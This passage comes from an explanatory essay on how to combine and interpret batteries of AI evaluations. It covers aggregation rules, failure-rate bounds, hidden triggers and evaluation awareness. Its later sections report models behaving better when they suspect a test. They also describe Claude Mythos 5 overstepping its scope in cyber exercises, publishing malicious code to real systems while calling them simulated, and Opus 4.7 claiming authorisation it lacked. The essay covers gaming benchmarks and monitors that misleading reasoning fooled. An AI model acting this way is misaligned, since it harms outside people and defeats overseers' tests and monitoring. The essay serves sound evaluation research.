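The problem in the last column is especially relevant to language models, because stronger models tend to do better on many tests at once. A tester who looked only at the first row would think coherence had passed. Paleka and colleagues in effect checked discriminant validity when they found that their consistency checks tracked forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a general exam did.

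Tests of the same property should agree across a mixed group of systems, because some have the property and others lack it. Among systems that all have the property, or all lack it, the tests' errors should be independent. Testers seldom know which systems have the property, so a high correlation could come from the property or from a flaw the tests share.

Using a language model as a judge can introduce such a flaw. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings did not. A researcher who used only model judges could have mistaken this agreement for convergent validity. Model judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated much more strongly with the length of the replies than human ratings did (0.87 compared with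 0.44).

*Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, found that validity problems are common in language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many benchmarks aimed to measure something that their creators had defined vaguely or that researchers define differently. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Pooling scores from such benchmarks would make the total look more precise without clarifying what it measures.

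### Average, minimum or a pass on every test

Often testers don't know the likelihood ratios, so they combine scores by a simpler rule. The choice can decide which system wins:

| System | Coherence | Self-correction | Calibration | Average | Minimum | At least 60 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 20 | No |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Yes |

Averaging test scores lets strength on one test make up for weakness on another, as in Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score. This is reasonable if the tests are all noisy measurements of the same thing. But the average would be a poor guide for a hospital that can't use a badly calibrated system, however coherent it is.

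The lowest score in a battery of tests reflects bad luck as well as weakness. If a system's true score is 70 on every test and random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, its lowest score will average about 64 in a battery of five tests and 61 in a battery of twenty. Comparing lowest scores therefore requires batteries of the same size.

If coherent systems pass each of five independent tests 90% of the time, requiring a pass on every test will reject 41% of them. The rule also ignores how many tests a system failed. If incoherent systems pass each test half the time, learning that a system failed at least one test divides the odds that it is coherent by about 2.4, whereas learning that it failed all five divides them by 3,125.

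How test results combine depends on whether the claim needs all of them or whether they each support the same claim, and Bloomfield and Rushby discuss both cases in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). A buyer who needs a system to be coherent, self-correcting and calibrated, and is 90% confident of each, can be about 73% (0.9³) confident of all three if the properties are independent. If nothing is known about how the properties are related, the safe figure is 70%, because the three 10% doubts could add up to 30%. But three different tests of coherence should usually increase confidence in coherence, so multiplying the confidence from each would give the wrong answer. Bloomfield and Rushby used to apply these calculations throughout a safety argument, but no longer recommend that.

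A more ambitious approach is to estimate a latent variable, as Smolin and Wilder did from sixteen answers. This approach can give more weight to informative tests, but the variable that best explains the scores may be general ability or a bias. *CARE* (2026) therefore models the factors that mislead several judges at once, such as a liking for long or formal answers, separately from the quality it is trying to estimate. According to Kohli, this method reduces the error in combined scores by up to 25%. In Kohli's own experiments, older methods that weight judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Even when a method separates two factors, the tester still has to decide which is the property and which is the bias.

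### Neighbouring facts as evidence of belief

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence*, use Bayes' rule to infer a state inside the model from several of its answers. They first found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One was which Brazilian had been vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. When the prompt contained misleading material, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model answered these questions correctly only 33.8% of the time.

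They wanted to predict which answers would survive, so they also asked about related facts, on average about eight per question. They suppose that the model either has a structured belief, in which related facts fit together, or has memorised the answer in isolation. Both kinds of model answer the original question equally well. A model with a structured belief will almost certainly get the related facts right too, and its answers to them are independent of one another. A model that has memorised the answer in isolation does little better than chance on the related facts.

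Under these assumptions, if a model gets each neighbouring fact right 95% of the time with a structured belief and 30% of the time without one, eight right answers multiply the odds that it has a structured belief by (0.95 / 0.3)⁸, or about 10,000. But a model that had memorised each neighbouring fact separately would also get them all right, so the ratio between structured belief and memorisation would be close to 1. The calculation excludes this kind of imitator by assuming that a model without a structured belief does badly on the neighbouring facts.

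Xu and colleagues calculate their actual score differently. They multiply the share of right answers to the original question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. If the model is always right on the original question and right 90% of the time on every neighbour, the score is 0.9 whether there are two neighbours or eight, even though eight should be much stronger evidence under their assumptions. The score also requires an answer key, so it measures how much the model knows about a topic as well as whether its answers fit together.

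The score is still a useful predictor. For each of four open models, Xu and colleagues took the questions the model had answered perfectly and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When other agents gave misleading answers, accuracy fell by 11–19% on the high-scoring questions and by 23–29% on the low-scoring ones. This supports a claim about how stable answers are under pressure, whether or not the model has a structured belief.

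### Withholding a verdict

Some testers refuse to combine results when an important part is missing. In *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) propose TCAS, a framework for properties that theories link to consciousness, such as a system's ability to monitor itself. TCAS uses four kinds of evidence: the system's behaviour, its internal workings, its reactions to deliberate changes in the test, and human ratings that show how far its style alone makes it seem conscious.

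Hughes and Nguyen could test GPT-5.2 Pro only from outside. The model scored 0.803 out of 1 on behaviour, after a deduction for answers that varied with the wording. But it passed none of the four tests that changed the conditions, such as by encouraging it to exaggerate or play down its abilities. Averaging the two results would have given about 0.4, which looks like moderate support. Hughes and Nguyen gave no overall probability, because they had no human ratings and no evidence from inside the model.

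Bayes' rule doesn't require this refusal, since a tester can leave out a test that nobody ran and use the others. The refusal makes sense here because the human ratings help determine how much weight to give the behavioural score. If a fluent style alone can produce a high score, that score's likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

The trial used only three behavioural questions, each in five wordings. GPT-5.2 Pro scored its own answers, which Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge as a limitation. If the missing evidence became available, the framework would start from a sceptical prior and discount evidence that shares a source. These precautions are sensible, but the final probability would depend partly on the weights and the size of the discount, which someone has to choose.

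### Questioning a claim without an authority

Khan and Prithula (2025), in *VECTOR7*, set out a battery for judging a single claim when nobody has an answer key. Suppose a chatbot says that someone has checked a dataset for bias. The tester asks it to:

- describe the procedure step by step
- say who did the check, when and with what tool
- carry out a similar check now
- answer the question in different words
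- say whether the claim would hold in another setting
- provide evidence that others can verify
- list its assumptions and doubts.

Each test is passed, failed, inconclusive or skipped. If two answers contradict each other, any passes among them become inconclusive. The claim's strength is the weighted share of passes among the tests that were passed or failed. Its coverage is those tests' share of the total weight of all seven tests. Khan and Prithula call a claim credible if its coverage is at least 60% and its strength at least 75%. With equal weights, two passes and five skipped tests give a strength of 100% but a coverage of only 29%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". It is a good idea to report coverage separately, so that a system doesn't look reliable merely because it faced few tests.

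The rules are not entirely clear-cut. In one of the eight hypothetical examples, a claim passes three tests and fails two, for a strength of 60% and a coverage of 71%. It is not credible by the stated rule, but Khan and Prithula list it as inconclusive.

A bigger problem is that pooling requires statistical independence, which they explicitly say they don't mean. They call the tests independent because no result logically determines another. A chatbot that is good at inventing details could describe a plausible procedure, name a plausible tool and list plausible doubts without having checked anything. These passes would raise both strength and coverage, although they might all come from the same skill. The request for verifiable evidence can separate an honest chatbot from an inventive one, but only if the tester looks up the evidence.

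## What can a passed battery still miss?

A system that passes a battery of tests may still fail on one input in a thousand, fail under conditions the tests left out, or behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test. More tests of the same kind mainly help find the rare failures.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs. If a tester draws n inputs independently and at random, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

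(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

The agent that never contradicted itself on 200 pairs of statements could therefore still contradict itself on about 1.5% of such pairs. An agent with a higher rate would get through all 200 pairs without a contradiction less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.5%, because that probability would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

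The rule applies only to independent trials. If the 200 pairs come from 20 templates, and the system always handles pairs from the same template equally well or badly, the tester has only 20 independent trials and the bound is about 14%.

Engineers face this limit too. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini discussed aircraft systems that must have fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. In their Bayesian version of the problem, if a tester starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t / (t + s). A flawless year therefore gives only even odds of a second flawless year. To be much more confident, the tester needs other evidence, such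 as experience with similar systems or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could provide enough confidence when the required failure rate is so low.

An agent that handles a million tasks a day will make about one serious mistake a day if it fails on one task in a million. Ruling out that failure rate takes about three million trials without a failure.

### Conditions that the tests rarely include

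The 3/n rule assumes that test inputs resemble real ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates what a tester can learn when the two differ. One example is a self-driving car that developers test almost entirely without snow and then sell in a snowy region. Snow, the trigger, has probability ε in testing and a much higher probability δ in use. Without snow, the car drives exactly like a safe one.

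The probability that m random tests all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To see the trigger at least once with a probability of 1 − η, a tester therefore needs about

ln(1/η) / ε

tests. For ε = 0.001, this is 2,996 tests for a probability of 95% and 4,606 for 99%. The calculation is the 3/n rule in reverse, since ln 20 is about 3.

Now let L be the extra harm that the unsafe car does on a snowy trip, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all trips, it does at least δL more harm than the safe car. Srivastava proves that no method of estimating harm from m random tests can be accurate for both cars. For at least one of them, the average error is at least

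(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

This is a quarter of the difference in harm between the cars, multiplied by the probability that the tests never include snow. Suppose snow is present in 0.1% of tests and half of real trips, and every snowy trip ends in the worst harm (L = 1):

| Random tests | Probability that none includes snow | Smallest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.046 |
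| 3,000 | 5% | 0.006 |

The formula gives a cautious result. After a few tests without snow, the tester can't tell whether the true harm is 0 or 0.5. An estimate of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 either way, about twice the error in the first row.

These are worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers. Like the machines that no finite experiment can separate, they show what is possible. They also assume that a model with a trigger behaves exactly like one without it whenever the trigger is absent, so the tester gets no warning. A real car that drives badly in snow might also brake late in heavy rain, which would give the tester some warning.

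More importantly, a tester who thinks of snow can include more of it in the tests. Raising its share from 0.1% to 10% cuts the number of tests needed from about 3,000 to 30. Srivastava also gives a bound for testers who choose each input in light of earlier answers, but in its proof the trigger is spread randomly over the inputs, so earlier answers give no clue to where it is. That trigger is also as rare in use as in testing, so the bound is tiny, at most 0.00025 for ε = 0.001 and L = 1. To make a trigger common in use but practically impossible to find in testing, Srivastava has to rely on a standard but unproven assumption from cryptography.

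Another of Srivastava's results seems to favour access to the inside. It gives the tester an activation probe that detects the trigger, and samples from real use. If γ is the share of trigger cases that the probe catches minus its false-alarm rate, the tester can estimate the harm to within r, with a probability of at least 1 − η, from

18 / (γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use and as many from testing. With γ = 0.85, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, that is about 55,000 of each. But if the tester could judge the outcomes of real use directly, a standard statistical bound shows that 738 samples would give the same accuracy without any probe. The advantage therefore comes largely from seeing real use. The tester also has to know the probe's error rates, and measuring those takes examples of a trigger that nobody may have identified yet.

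### When the test is the condition

Evaluation awareness can create a trigger of this kind. If a model behaves well only when it believes it is being tested, the absence of any sign of a test triggers the bad behaviour. That condition holds in nearly all real use but may be rare in a battery.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the runs that it takes for tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises 80% of test runs as tests, the tester will measure a rate of 1.8%. In ordinary use, where it suspects nothing, the rate will be 5%. In general, if this suspicion is the only relevant difference,

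rate in use − rate in tests = (a − b) × (h₀ − h₁)

Test results are biased when a model suspects a test more or less often during testing than in ordinary use, and its rate of harmful behaviour changes when it suspects one. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway causes no bias. A tester therefore needs to know how recognition affects behaviour, as well as how often it happens, to judge how far to trust the results.

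A clean record may provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it does not classify a run as a test. If a model passes 200 runs but classifies 190 of them as tests, only the other 10 show how it behaves otherwise. With no failures in those 10 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that condition is 26%.

Researchers measure whether models recognise tests in several ways that aren't comparable. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. This shows that a model can tell when asked, but it doesn't show that the model would consider the question unprompted. Other researchers count how often models remark, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the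 model, reported such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit.

Such counts can rise for incidental reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports roughly 30% more of these remarks than for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and less to a change in how the model reasoned about tests.

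For its newest models, Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened behaviour. This leaves h₀ − h₁ in the formula above unknown.

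To estimate how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers change the awareness and keep the situation the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes doing this by editing a model's written reasoning. When researchers removed passages about being in a test, covert misbehaviour became more frequent. When they inserted such passages from other transcripts, it became less frequent. Neither change had a complete effect, possibly because removing the words leaves some unspoken awareness in place. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs of awareness in Mythos Preview, then suppressed them to see whether behaviour changed. This covers unspoken awareness too, but the result depends on how accurately the researchers identified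 those signs, and suppressing activations may disturb other things.

### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

A tester cannot simply mark down the score of a model that recognises tests, because such models do not always behave better. In several incidents in 2026, models that described their surroundings as a simulation behaved worse.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated.

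In July Anthropic concluded from such statements that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on its statements. One reason was an experiment in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise signs that the systems were real, but it usually explained them away or ignored them.

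The investigators also edited the transcripts of two incidents shortly before a harmful step and let the model continue:

| Model | What the investigators added | Continued against the outside target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it was a live public system | 0% by the original route |
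| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of cases in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from 11% to 88%, but the model acted much as before. A tester who measured only its stated belief would have expected a large change in behaviour. Opus 4.7 readily said that its target was a real company, and the important factor was whether it had permission. When the investigators asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of cases, but when they asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. Asking whether a model thinks it is being tested is therefore too coarse, since these two models responded to different features of the same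 kind of exercise.

Short tests can also miss an agent's tendency to go beyond the scope of its task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time immediately after a reminder to stay within scope, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A test that measured only its decision right after the reminder would have made the model look much more obedient than it was over a long run.

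When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are hard to apply to real use because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Every model that acted harmfully had also reasoned, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake.

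The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in exercises where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Test scores alone can't settle this, because both explanations predict the same improvement.

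### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour so far from what its developers intended. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. With the behaviour appearing at a rate of 82%, two runs of such an exercise would have had a 97% chance of revealing it, so rarity can't explain why the audits missed it.

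The tests also lacked the statistical power to detect a difference that turned out to matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without this practice did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers removing the practice tasks a mistake.

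METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a similarly mixed judgement about Anthropic's evidence as a whole. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of its alignment assessment, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

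This criticism concerns the assessment's power. If the assessment would have looked much the same for a more dangerous model, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it provides little evidence even if its conclusion is correct. An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also stops holding as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to METR than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the internal version. Readers of the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

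### Training to the test

Training systems on a test weakens the evidence that a pass provides. A pass on the earlier consistency check had a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If developers train incoherent systems on similar questions until 85% of them pass, the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Such training produces the imitators that no number of passes can rule out.

Developers can weaken a test by using its scores to choose between versions of a model, even if they never train on the questions. If ten versions are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above that version's true level.

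Outsiders can seldom tell how much of a model's success on a battery is due to training to the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to game them.

The response to the 2026 incidents shows why the problem is difficult to avoid. Anthropic now trains models on tasks that it has made impossible and rewards them for stopping, and it has added an impossible cybersecurity exercise to its standard tests. Training against a known failure is sensible, but a model that passes the new exercise may have learned to respect limits in general, or only to recognise impossible exercises. Anthropic gave a version of Mythos 5 more of this training and tested it in simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. It averaged about 2.8 on a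 scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is evidence that what the model learned extends beyond the training tasks, though the scenarios came from Anthropic's usual auditing tool and may share its weaknesses.

### What the remedies can and can't do

Fresh questions prevent a model from passing by remembering the answers. Forecasting questions work especially well because nobody knows the answers yet. But a new question in a familiar format still looks like a test, and the model may have learned the format.

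Hidden tests make it harder to train on a battery, as long as someone other than the developer holds the questions. They become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who receives a score after every attempt can keep the versions that score best without seeing the questions. The holder therefore has to limit attempts or report only coarse results. The model may also still recognise that it is being tested, since the questions are hidden only from its developer.

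Realistic settings address that problem more directly, and they also make sense given the finding that questionnaires may not predict an agent's conduct. But they are difficult to build. Anthropic notes that messages from simulated people can reveal that a scenario is a test because a language model wrote them. Adding real systems makes a test more convincing, but AISI's exercises show that the model's mistakes then affect people who never agreed to take part. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Testers can partly avoid the conflict between realism and safety by replaying records of real tasks with simulated tools, though the replay has to stay believable when the model does something the original agent didn't.

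Monitoring after release has the advantage that it observes the conditions people care about. The 3/n rule then applies to real use, with one correction. If a monitor catches only a share s of failures, n tasks without a detected failure leave an upper bound of

3 / (n × s)

If a monitor flags no failures in a million tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6 per million if the monitor catches half of all failures, and about 300 per million if it catches 1%.

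Testers therefore have to measure the monitor's performance as well. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when it was given only the actions and their results. Newer monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment caught the incidents reliably, but Anthropic had built them to detect this kind of behaviour, so the incidents are a favourable test for them.

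Monitoring that only reviews records afterwards detects a failure once the damage is done. This is acceptable for a wrong answer or a refund that someone can reverse. For a failure that must not happen even once, developers need a safeguard that limits the damage when the model misbehaves, such as a test environment that really has no connection to the internet.
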